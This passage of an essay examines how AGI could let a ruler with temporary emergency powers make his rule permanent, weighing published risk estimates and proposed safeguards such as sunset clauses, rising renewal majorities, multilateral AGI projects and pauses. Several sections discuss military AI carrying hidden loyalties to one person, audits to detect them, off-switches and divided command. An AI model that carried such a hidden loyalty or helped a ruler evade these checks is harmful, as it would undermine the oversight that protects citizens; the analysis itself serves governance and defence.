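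He might also stay because he thinks it is right. MacAskill writes that failing to lock in your values might seem "morally reckless", because a liberal or a fascist who leaves the future open risks the other taking power. Mary I of England spent five years restoring Catholicism and had Protestants burned. She died childless in 1558, and within six months her half-sister Elizabeth's parliament had outlawed the Catholic Mass. Mary believed her subjects' souls were at stake, so she would probably have thought it a sin not to bind her successors if she could. A ruler like her may be harder to remove than a corrupt one, who might accept a bribe to leave.

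This reasoning also appeals to people nobody would call tyrants. Finnveden and colleagues suggest in *AGI and Lock-In* that libertarians might want very long-lasting protections for individual freedom. People who don't know what the future should look like might still want to guarantee good conditions for deciding, and many groups might agree that nobody should ever use weapons that could end civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues also think the world's values might stop changing without much effort from anyone if people had invented every major technology, had stopped ageing, and could easily give AI any goal without making it less effective.

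AGI would strengthen some of these motives. A president who wants only to survive the turmoil of his own lifetime may need a very stable regime, and if he never ages, he can enjoy its benefits for much longer. MacAskill adds that superintelligent advisers would tell him that he could stay in power and exactly how. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, suggests that even elected governments might become more interested in permanence. They now see their job as improving people's lives, which requires change, but once technology has delivered most of the improvements it can, they would give up less by keeping things as they are.

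### Reasons to leave

Some rulers have given up power voluntarily, as Sulla did. The emperor Diocletian retired in AD 305 after a serious illness, and Charles V, who ruled Spain and the Holy Roman Empire, began giving up his titles in 1555, when gout had nearly crippled him. But after AGI, medicine might prevent such illnesses and machines could do most of a ruler's work, so these cases may make voluntary departure look more likely than it would be.

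A ruler may also have limited wants. If the president wants only comfort, safety and a few monuments, a tiny part of an AGI economy would pay for them, and he would gain little by controlling the rest. But in such a rich world, keeping control might also require little sacrifice. He might leave if someone could guarantee his comfort and safety afterwards, but human governments have trouble making such guarantees. A ruler with unlimited ambitions who cares as much about the distant future as about the present has a stronger reason to stay, because he wants to decide how most of the resources in space are used.

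Power might belong to a group that cannot agree on what to make permanent. If five generals seize a government together, some might want a religious state, others a secular one, and others just more money for the army. Their disagreement might stop them from making one set of values permanent, but they could still agree to keep everyone else out of power. The five of them could then still change the country's future, while its other citizens would have no say in it.

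The president could also change his mind. Finnveden and colleagues leave open the possibility that most people would reach fairly similar views about what is good if they thought for long enough. If so, a dictator who reflected might eventually rule well or hand over power. MacAskill is less hopeful, because moral progress often depends on open debate and on pressure to answer opponents. The president could ask an AI to argue against him, but he could escape that pressure by switching it off.

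Only some rulers will leave for these reasons. Suppose that one ruler in five would never give up power. If ten rulers in a row could stay for ever, there would be an 89% chance that at least one would. Karnofsky similarly argues that a society that opposes lock-in keeps getting chances to change its mind, whereas one that favours it could become permanently locked in within a few years.

### How good the evidence on dictators' personalities is

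MacAskill thinks the people likely to become global dictators are more likely than others to have the "dark tetrad" traits of sadism, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). He thinks they would be more likely than an average person to do extremely bad things with their power, such as torturing enemies for entertainment. This is plausible, because someone who has beaten every rival in a violent regime has probably been ruthless. But there is little evidence for his view.

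His bibliography lists two popular articles, Scientific American's *The Psychology of Dictatorship* and *Psychopathology of Dictators* (2020). Both draw on the same few studies by the psychologists Frederick Coolidge and Daniel Segal. In one of these studies (Coolidge, 2007), five academic historians filled in a personality questionnaire about Hitler, and his average scores for paranoid, antisocial and narcissistic personality disorder were nearly three standard deviations above normal. Eleven Iraqis who had known Saddam Hussein for a median of 24 years also gave him high scores. For Kim Jong-il, the researchers relied on a single psychiatrist.

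The historians agreed fairly well with one another, but they all knew about the Holocaust when they answered. A high score for sadism may therefore describe what Hitler did more than it explains why. It doesn't show that a questionnaire would have singled him out in 1920. Three notorious men are also a poor guide to dictators in general, let alone to a president who has just received emergency powers from a legislature.

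Researchers disagree even about these three. Published correlations between Kim's profile and Hitler's range from 0.20, as quoted in Scoblete's *The Psychology of Dictatorship* (2011), to 0.76. The psychiatrist rated Kim highly paranoid. But the Unit for the Study of Personality in Politics, a research group at a Minnesota college, assessed him in 2003 and did not find him paranoid or delusional, and its director considered him relatively averse to conflict.

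*The peculiar personality of strongmen* (2020), a larger study, does compare autocrats with other politicians. More than 1,800 scholars rated 157 leaders who had competed in elections between 2016 and 2019. The 14 with autocratic tendencies, including Vladimir Putin, Viktor Orbán and Donald Trump, scored higher than the others for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. This supports part of MacAskill's claim, but all 14 had run for election, none had absolute power, and the three traits do not include sadism. The scholars may also have given worse scores to leaders they disliked. When seven Belgian political experts rated Trump's personality, they disagreed about most of his traits.

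AGI might also change who gains power. Someone who takes power through control of an AI company may need more technical foresight, and less skill at intimidating rivals, than Stalin did. On present evidence, dark traits are probably more common among autocrats than among other leaders, but nobody knows how much more common they would be among people who could rule for ever. These traits matter more for how badly a permanent ruler would treat people than for whether he would stay, because a ruler can have other reasons to want permanence, as Mary I could have had in wanting to keep England Catholic.

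### What the published estimates measure

Few people have put numbers on the danger, and those who have were estimating different things.

| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan, quoted on Econlib | 5% | The chance that a totalitarian world government emerges in the next thousand years and lasts at least a thousand |
| 80,000 Hours | 0.3% | The chance, over roughly the next century, that a leader gains a decisive advantage and entrenches totalitarian rule |
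| MacAskill, for Forethought | About a third | The expected fall this century in the variance of the future's value, from all causes |

Caplan gave his 5% estimate in 2008, with conditions that people often leave out, though 80,000 Hours quotes the full passage. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall over the next thousand years, and 25% if it falls to one. If these were the only two possibilities, the overall 5% would imply about a 20% chance of ending up with one country, so his estimate depends largely on how likely he thinks a world government is.

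His other conditions concern genetic screening for personality traits. If it becomes cheap and accurate, his figure falls to 3% if people stay free to make their own reproductive choices, but rises to 10% if the government regulates it extensively. Caplan explains in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom* that a totalitarian regime might protect itself with genetic tests instead of searching for sceptical thoughts. He considers genetic engineering a fantastic opportunity when parents control it. On Econlib, he advised readers not to lose sleep over any of this, and said that anyone frightened about their own future after reading his chapter was taking him too seriously.

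Caplan's 5% is the risk of a totalitarian regime that lasts a thousand years. An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile wrongly called it the risk of "perpetual totalitarianism" and said the true risk was much lower. His estimate covers the chance of such a regime arising over ten centuries. If the risk is the same in each, it is about 0.5% per century, close to the 0.3% in the current profile, which Stephen Clare wrote in 2024.

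Clare's figure is the product of three guesses: a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that someone tries it, and a 5% chance that they succeed. The first guess looks low. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and Finnveden and colleagues think AGI would more likely than not make very long stability possible. Together these imply a chance of at least 40%. The second guess also looks low, because a ruler would have many motives to try and many rulers might get the opportunity. Raising the first guess to 40% and the second to 75% would bring Clare's figure to 1.5%.

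Clare chose 5% for the third partly because he expects other people to resist, so the low estimate is no reason to stop resisting. He says he is very unsure of all three numbers. He has also tried 10%, 3% and 1% for a similar chain of events, which gives a chance of about 1 in 30,000, roughly a hundredth of the published figure. 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at "much less than 1%".

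Caplan's and Clare's estimates both leave out some permanent dictatorships. Clare's calculation includes only cases where the regime has a decisive advantage over rivals, although his profile suggests that the most likely danger may be a totalitarian ruler entrenching himself in a single powerful country. Both men also estimated only the risk of totalitarianism, but MacAskill thinks a dictator who had designed his subjects to support him could rule without it.

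MacAskill's own figure isn't a probability of dictatorship at all. Variance measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. Suppose the future will be either wonderful or terrible, with even odds. If there is a one-in-three chance that events this century settle which it will be, and the odds otherwise stay even, the expected variance falls by a third. But it also falls by a third if events settle nothing and are merely certain to shift the odds to about 79–21, in one direction or the other. (With a chance p of a wonderful future, the variance is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.17 at 79–21.)

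MacAskill expects most of the fall to come from causes other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. Those causes include dictatorship, but also a lasting guarantee of human rights or a fair division of the stars. Someone could accept his figure and still think a permanent dictatorship very unlikely.

### Multiplying the five premises

The argument about the emergency president has five premises. Each percentage below assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the percentages in a column gives the chance that he ends up ruling the world permanently. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates. The cautious column is for someone who doubts most of the argument, and the pessimistic column is for someone who finds it convincing.

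| Premise | Cautious | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| He can lengthen his short rule | 30% | 80% |
| He lasts until AGI can stabilise his regime | 20% | 70% |
| AGI removes the usual causes of collapse | 30% | 80% |
| He turns control at home into world dominance | 5% | 40% |
| He chooses to stay, and goes on choosing it | 50% | 90% |
| **All five** | **0.045%, or 1 in 2,200** | **16%** |

Neither column is absurd, but the pessimistic result is about 360 times the cautious one. The columns never differ by more than a factor of eight on any one premise, but these differences multiply. They differ most on world dominance. Without that premise, the chance that the ruler permanently rules at least his own country is 0.9% in the cautious column and 40% in the pessimistic one.

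Both columns start with a president who already has emergency powers in a leading AI country. If the chance of such a president appearing before AGI is only 10%, the totals fall to about 1 in 22,000 and 1.6%. The totals rise again if several rulers get a similar opportunity.

Guessing each premise's probability separately and multiplying the results can also make the danger look too small, because the premises are connected. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, AI greatly helps rulers and each premise has a 90% chance of being true. In the other, it doesn't, and each has a 30% chance. Each premise then has a 60% chance on average, and multiplying five of those gives 8%. But the real chance that all five are true is about 30%, because they tend to be true together.

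### Whether early events wash out

Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point in his own case that this could be the most important century. By lock-in he meant that things like who holds power or which ideology dominates stay fixed indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. Like Finnveden and colleagues, he thought technology could remove most of the causes of past instability. He was less sure it could remove competition between societies, because governments with advanced technology could still attack one another.

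He described three possible futures. Governments might be able to fix whatever they liked about their societies. Competition might continue but have a predictable result, with the most aggressive and hardest-working beings filling the galaxy. Or the world might stay unpredictable, perhaps because people deliberately kept it that way. He argued that if which of these happens is determined this century, it could be the most important century, even if the world stays unpredictable.

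Karnofsky was "far from confident" in this thinking, but he didn't believe most of his case depended on it. Even if lock-in is impossible, he thought, this could be people's last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. He saw a more serious weakness in the possibility that advanced AI won't change the world very quickly, or very much at all.

A broader objection is that the effects of anything people do now will "wash out" over a long enough time. Hitler's empire was gone within twelve years, and few people could name a decision from 3000 BC that still makes a predictable difference. People who make this objection often treat human extinction as an exception because it would be permanent, and conclude that preventing it matters far more than trying to improve the future of a civilisation that survives.

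MacAskill replies that extinction is less of an exception than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it is more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. On those figures, there is only about a one in four chance that human extinction would leave our region empty. Otherwise, it would change who lived there. Someone who regrets that change must believe that a human civilisation would be better than its replacement. If they are willing to make that judgement, they can't refuse on principle to compare a future under American dominance with one under Chinese dominance, or a dictatorship with a democracy.

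He also denies that past change guarantees future change. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always ends up in one slot. The comparison illustrates the claim but doesn't prove it, because friction slows the ball and history may have nothing similar. MacAskill suggests that technologies that let rulers avoid death, rebellion and foreign attack could play that role. The objection therefore depends on whether a regime's hazard rate would keep falling fast enough for the regime to last.

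Even a permanent outcome might depend little on any particular decision. The senators who killed Caesar hoped to save the republic, but seventeen years later Augustus controlled Rome. Stopping the emergency president would change the distant future only if the next person with the same opportunity is less likely to take it.

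## How temporary power could be kept temporary

A law can restrain this president and later ones only if someone can enforce it against them. When the emergency president's three-year term ends, someone has to declare that his orders are no longer valid, and the police and the army have to act on that declaration. The expiry date won't end his power if he appointed the judges who would make the declaration and the machines obey only him.

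### Who has to act when the time runs out

A sunset clause makes a law lapse on a fixed date unless someone renews it. If renewal takes a vote of the legislature, the clause helps the law's opponents, who no longer need a majority to repeal it because its supporters need one to keep it.

The United States gave up most of the advantage of automatic expiry in its law on national emergencies. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but he can do that by publishing a notice. Congress can pass a resolution to end it sooner, but since 1985 the president has been able to veto that resolution. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed their resolution, and the House's vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell short of the required two-thirds. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979,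 and every president since has renewed it.

Making the legislature vote on each renewal is safer, but members can get into the habit of voting yes. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress set sixteen of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. Members voted freely, but the police and intelligence agencies had come to rely on the powers, and few members wanted to be blamed for the next attack.

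The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that renewing emergency powers should require increasingly large majorities. After a brief first period, an emergency would need a simple majority to continue for two months, then 60%, then 70%, and then 80% for every two months after that. This is the opposite of lock-in escape velocity, because renewals get harder to win. A president with a loyal 55% of the legislature could renew his powers indefinitely if a simple majority were enough, but he would lose the second vote under Ackerman's rules. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a simple majority for the first extension and 60% for later ones.

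A supermajority requirement cannot restrain a president who can decide who votes. Germany's Enabling Act won 83% of the votes cast, with the Communists kept out, so it would have met even Ackerman's final threshold of 80%. Requiring a larger majority for each renewal therefore works only while legislators are safe from arrest. Each term also has to be shorter than the time a ruler needs to take over the legislature, and the four years that the Enabling Act gave Hitler were far too long.

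Dividing command of the armed forces is another safeguard, because a ruler who wants to stay must win over several commanders. But this safeguard fails if one person can replace them all. In Saudi Arabia the army and the National Guard long answered to different branches of the royal family. In November 2017 the authorities detained the prince who led the Guard, and the king dismissed him. His removal left the crown prince, who was already defence minister, with no armed rival.

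### Expiry dates after AGI

In his Forethought essay on how to make the future better, MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after, say, twenty years unless people reauthorise them. He thinks this is most useful where nobody yet knows the right answer, as with the rights of AI systems, the use of space, and perhaps the control of any project to build AGI. Thomas Jefferson similarly suggested to James Madison in 1789 that every law should expire after 19 years, and called enforcing one for longer "an act of force and not of right". Madison replied that a government that needed regular renewal might lapse before anyone had agreed on a replacement.

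Madison's worry becomes more serious when the army is automated. If the president's authority over the army expired while the legislature was deadlocked, the machines would have to obey someone else or nobody. The law would need to give them a limited task for that period, such as defending the borders, and specify who could end it.

Twenty years might also be far too long. If AI made technology advance twenty times faster than normal, a law with a twenty-year term would last through 400 years' worth of change. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a set amount of computation. But somebody would have to measure the computation, and a ruler who owned the data centres could under-report it.

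An expiry date can't protect anyone by itself, so other safeguards need to be in place by the time it arrives. The measures in this table would block the argument for permanent rule at different steps.

| Measure | Step it would interrupt | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Short terms with rising majorities | Lengthening a short rule | The legislature, before it grants the powers |
| Military AI that refuses unlawful orders | Lengthening a short rule, and using AGI to end the risk of mutiny | AI companies, the armed forces and the head of state |
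| Audits for hidden loyalties | Using AGI to secure a regime without anyone noticing | AI companies, which would have to open their models and records |
| Shared access to advanced AI | Lasting until AGI by out-planning everyone else | AI companies and security agencies |
| A multilateral AGI project on interim terms | Turning control at home into world dominance | The leading country, its allies and the makers of chips |
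| A pause in AI development | Lasting until AGI, because the wait gets longer | The leading country, and any rival close behind it |

None of these measures changes what a ruler wants. A believable promise of safety after he leaves office might, but it would have to come from people he couldn't control.

### Limits built into the machines

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends training military AI to obey the law and arranging command so that no single person controls enough machines for a coup. Each human officer might command only a small group of machines, or a large force might need several officials to approve an order before it could act, and a court might be able to veto the order.

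Davidson and colleagues suggest more tentatively that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any human uprising at home. This would help when the president and the legislature each claim that the law is on their side, because the robots couldn't shoot legislators in either case and so wouldn't need to decide who was right. But the president might claim that the people in the chamber were foreign agents, and the robots could still do a great deal without shooting, such as locking the doors.

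Most other rules need someone to interpret them, and Davidson and colleagues see a danger in every candidate interpreter. If machines follow what a rule's author intended, the author could have intentions that the text doesn't reveal. If they follow a court, the court could seize power itself. Human soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed to be the government, but machines trained to defer to it might not. And if the machines interpret the text themselves, they might act on an unforeseen loophole. As a compromise, the AI could predict how judges acting in good faith would rule, although this is harder to define. Davidson and colleagues are most confident about testing the machines on as many strange and disputed cases as possible before deployment.

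An expiry date should be one of the easier limits to build in. Designers could make the machines stop taking the president's orders on a set date unless several separate bodies had each approved a renewal. Davidson and colleagues also want autonomous weapons to have a simple off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. This switch restrains the president only if someone else controls it, and a president with sole control could use it to protect himself from his own army.

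Contracts could support these rules because a government can't change a company's terms of service by itself, but it can switch to another company. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the department. A company's refusal is a weak safeguard unless its competitors also refuse or the law requires all of them to refuse.

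Rules about obedience achieve little if the AI secretly serves someone else, so Davidson and colleagues also want independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties. The auditors would need access to a model's internal workings, training data and development records. Developers could also split the work between teams, so that no executive alone could tamper with a model, and keep a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places. A matching fingerprint would prove that nobody had altered the model since the audit, but the model could still have a loyalty the auditors had missed.

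Buying military AI from several suppliers makes this kind of betrayal harder, since one company's machines could watch another's. But the suppliers must be independent throughout their supply chains. If five robot makers all use AI from the same developer, that developer could subvert all five.

Sharing access to AI would reduce the president's advantage even if his own systems were honest. Davidson and colleagues think AI that gives political and strategic advice should be available to the public wherever possible, and otherwise to legislators from every major party, auditors and many of the developer's staff. An opposition leader could then ask the AI which judge the president was likely to replace first. Davidson and colleagues would share hacking tools more cautiously, starting with people who secure critical systems, and would limit weapons research to a few government bodies that monitor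 one another. Legislators would also need a guaranteed share of computing power, because equal access to a model is of little use without enough computing power to use it.

Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while seizing power. They still expect the safeguards to help, because many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. The emergency president fits this description well, since he may not have planned to seize power when the legislature voted. The safeguards would have helped less against Caesar, who was willing to start a civil war. Davidson and colleagues point out that even powerful leaders have a reason to agree to strong rules while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power.

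### The Intelsat model

At least one powerful country has accepted a time limit on its control of an important technology. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe how the United States and its allies set up Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. In 1964 they signed agreements that everyone understood to be interim. The United States had 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5% from other members, so the United States couldn't make them alone. Most decisions were unanimous.

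The interim agreements obliged the United States to call talks on a permanent arrangement. The talks began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% and ended the American company COMSAT's management of the system after a transition that lasted until 1979. So the United States, the dominant member, gave up its majority roughly on schedule, without a war or a collapse.

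The United States had agreed to this because it wanted to move quickly and make the early technical choices itself. It expected its lead to shrink anyway, and its negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as they could. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that a country whose lead in AGI was growing might be less willing to make the same trade. A more basic difference is that a country that had controlled AGI for nine years might no longer need anything from its partners, whereas the many satellites the United States had by 1973 didn't help it ignore the other members.

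MacAskill tried to address this in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". He calls it work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential for making chips. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The United States would get 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as whom the AI should obey and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders.

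The treaty classes enforcement as a major decision, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could block enforcement against itself. Protection against the United States would therefore have to be physical. Half the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the AI model and divide it among the founders, so that nobody could use it unless two-thirds of them agreed.

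Giving other leaders switches that can shut down the American data centres comes closer than any vote to putting enforcement outside the president's control. He could still send in troops to try to disable the switches before anyone used them. The other leaders would have to act within hours, knowing that acting on a false alarm would shut down the most valuable machines in the world.

The interim terms may also last too long. The draft requires a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. But an intelligence explosion might produce a century of progress in five years, so the interim terms could cover the whole period in which someone might gain unbeatable power. A deadline a few months after AGI would be safer, if governments could negotiate that fast.

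The United States might join to share costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines. MacAskill thinks such threats are unlikely today but would become more plausible if governments believed that AGI was close.

### Whether to centralise power at all

In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. The project's board would decide what the AI obeys, and the AI could give the board more power than all other governments combined. They therefore want the project to be multilateral and explicitly temporary.

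They give a simple model of why more countries would help. Suppose each democratic leader has a 20% chance of having authoritarian ambitions. If one leader controls the project, the risk is 20%. If four would have to conspire, it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. This assumes the four leaders' ambitions are independent. A commenter who goes by Ebenezer Dukakis objected that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their political opponents at home, so one movement could win in many countries together. Suppose that happens 5% of the time, and each leader then has a 60% chance of being authoritarian, while each leader's average chance across all cases stays at 20%. The risk from four leaders rises to about 0.75%, nearly five times as high but still much lower than the 20% risk from one leader.

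A multilateral project would still concentrate enormous power. Pausing AI development, or stopping people from building dangerous systems, requires an authority that can inspect data centres, shut them down, and overrule companies and perhaps governments that would rather continue. If that authority also builds AGI, it has most of what a hegemon needs. Davidson and colleagues add that a single project leaves no equally advanced developer to check its AI for hidden loyalties and no competitors to push it to share its best systems.

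Leaving power dispersed has its own dangers. Companies and countries racing one another have less time to make AI safe, and each has to worry that a pause would let a rival overtake it. More developers also give thieves more places to steal a dangerous model from. A central project could slow down at the most dangerous moment and ban the worst uses of AI. But a commenter on the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop the project's technology from spreading among so many members. Another commenter, replying to MacAskill and Hadshar, would rather train AI on many small computers with many owners, but admitted that this might not be possible yet.

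The choice between competition and a central project depends partly on how likely each disaster is. Suppose, for illustration, that competition brings a 10% chance that people lose control of AI and a 2% chance of a permanent dictatorship. If the two outcomes are equally bad, a central project that halved the first risk to 5% would be worth having as long as the second stayed below 7%. Someone who thinks a central project is more likely than that to produce a dictatorship, or that dictatorship is the worse outcome, has more reason to prefer competition. MacAskill tentatively favours an international project over a purely American one, regulated private companies or a project led by the United Nations, but the concentration of power is one of his main hesitations.

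One way to reduce the danger is to separate the power to stop AI development from the power to carry it out. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites but has no bombs, so its director couldn't use them to seize power. It also can't force countries to comply. North Korea expelled its inspectors in December 2002 and tested a bomb less than four years later. An AI inspectorate would also depend on governments to act on what it found, which would make it both safer and weaker than a central AGI project.

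### Short pauses that people can extend

MacAskill's *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, on Forethought's newsletter, describes a way to use the escape-velocity process for good. "Viatopia" is his word for a society on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. People don't have to agree at the start on what that future is, or on how long they will need to find it. If the leading country paused advanced AI development for a month, it could extend the pause as often as needed, each time with better information and better AI advice than it has now.

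A constitution could also be temporary. Once AI reaches human level and does what people intend, the leading country could invite every other country to a one-month convention. If a month wasn't enough, the delegates could adopt a constitution that lasted only a year and then negotiate again. MacAskill thinks the process might take months or, if people insisted on doing all the thinking themselves, thousands of years.

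He works out a version of the plan in a separate note for Forethought. The United States would promise in advance to pause for a month when a panel of experts decided that an intelligence explosion was beginning. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates to help draft treaties on subjects such as new weapons, space and how to protect democracy once machines can do the work of soldiers. The United States would probably still make most of the decisions. To hold it to its promise, AI researchers could agree to stop work if it broke the plan, but they would have to make that threat before AI could replace them.

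The pause itself would hardly affect a dictator's chances of staying in power, because an average authoritarian ruler lasts about twelve years and so has less than a 1% chance of falling in any given month. The pause would matter because of the rules people would write during it. It would fail if the leading country was less than a month ahead, or if the treaties couldn't bind a country that was about to become far stronger than all the others. One commenter on the Forethought note worried that the panel might declare an intelligence explosion too early, or that everyone might wait for one that never came and neglect the dangers of gradual progress.

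OscarD, a commenter on the forum copy of the Forethought essay, agreed with MacAskill but saw a political problem. People who want AI to advance quickly may fear that a short pause would lead to a very long one. That fear is reasonable, since MacAskill openly hopes this could happen. OscarD didn't want supporters to hide the idea, but he thought that emphasising it could make it harder to build a coalition for even a one-month pause. Requiring much larger majorities for long pauses than for short ones might reassure some opponents.

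In a comment on the same Forethought essay, Jacob Watts argued that a series of conventions settling the world's rules for a month, then a year, then longer could be a gradual slide into lock-in. He is right that a series of temporary conventions and a slide into lock-in look the same from outside. If the first term lasted a month and each later term was twice as long as the one before, the arrangement would have governed the world for more than ten years by the end of its seventh term, and people might find it hard to remember how anything else worked.

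Whether temporary power becomes permanent depends on whether the people in charge can lose their jobs while the emergency arrangement continues. The United States held presidential elections on schedule in 1864 and 1944, during wars, so voters could have replaced the president without ending the war effort. If a pause in AI development has to last ten years, voters could replace the people running it in the same way. But if a president's emergency powers last as long as the pause, he has a strong reason never to end it.

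### What governments and companies agreed in 2026

The most prominent new measure of 2026 would do little to restrain a head of state. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that President Trump and six AI companies had signed a voluntary agreement. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company promised to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems. The accord doesn't create a common, government-appointed auditor or require any particular testing method.

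Such audits could catch a chief executive giving a model a hidden loyalty, if the auditors looked for one. But the accord names only cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems as dangers. The companies could therefore supply a president with loyal machines for his army without breaking any of these promises.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, also reports that the president ordered a voluntary system in June under which the government can examine advanced models before their public release. This could reveal dangerous systems early, but it could also widen the president's lead over his opponents if only his own officials saw the models. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy and report on the risks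 and opportunities of AI within 120 days. These officials will report to the president, whom an expiry date would have to restrain.

Anthropic also promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. These evaluators could learn more than an occasional audit would reveal, because they might see models that the public doesn't know about. But the companies still decide what evaluators see, as Anthropic did when METR reviewed its data. Illinois has gone further and passed a law on AI audits, but a state has no power over how the federal government commands its army.

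Congress has the power to require military AI to stop obeying a president whose term or emergency powers have ended, and to give the courts and both parties a way to verify that it would. If the president vetoed the bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto. The bill would have the best chance of becoming law while the president still expected it to restrain someone else.
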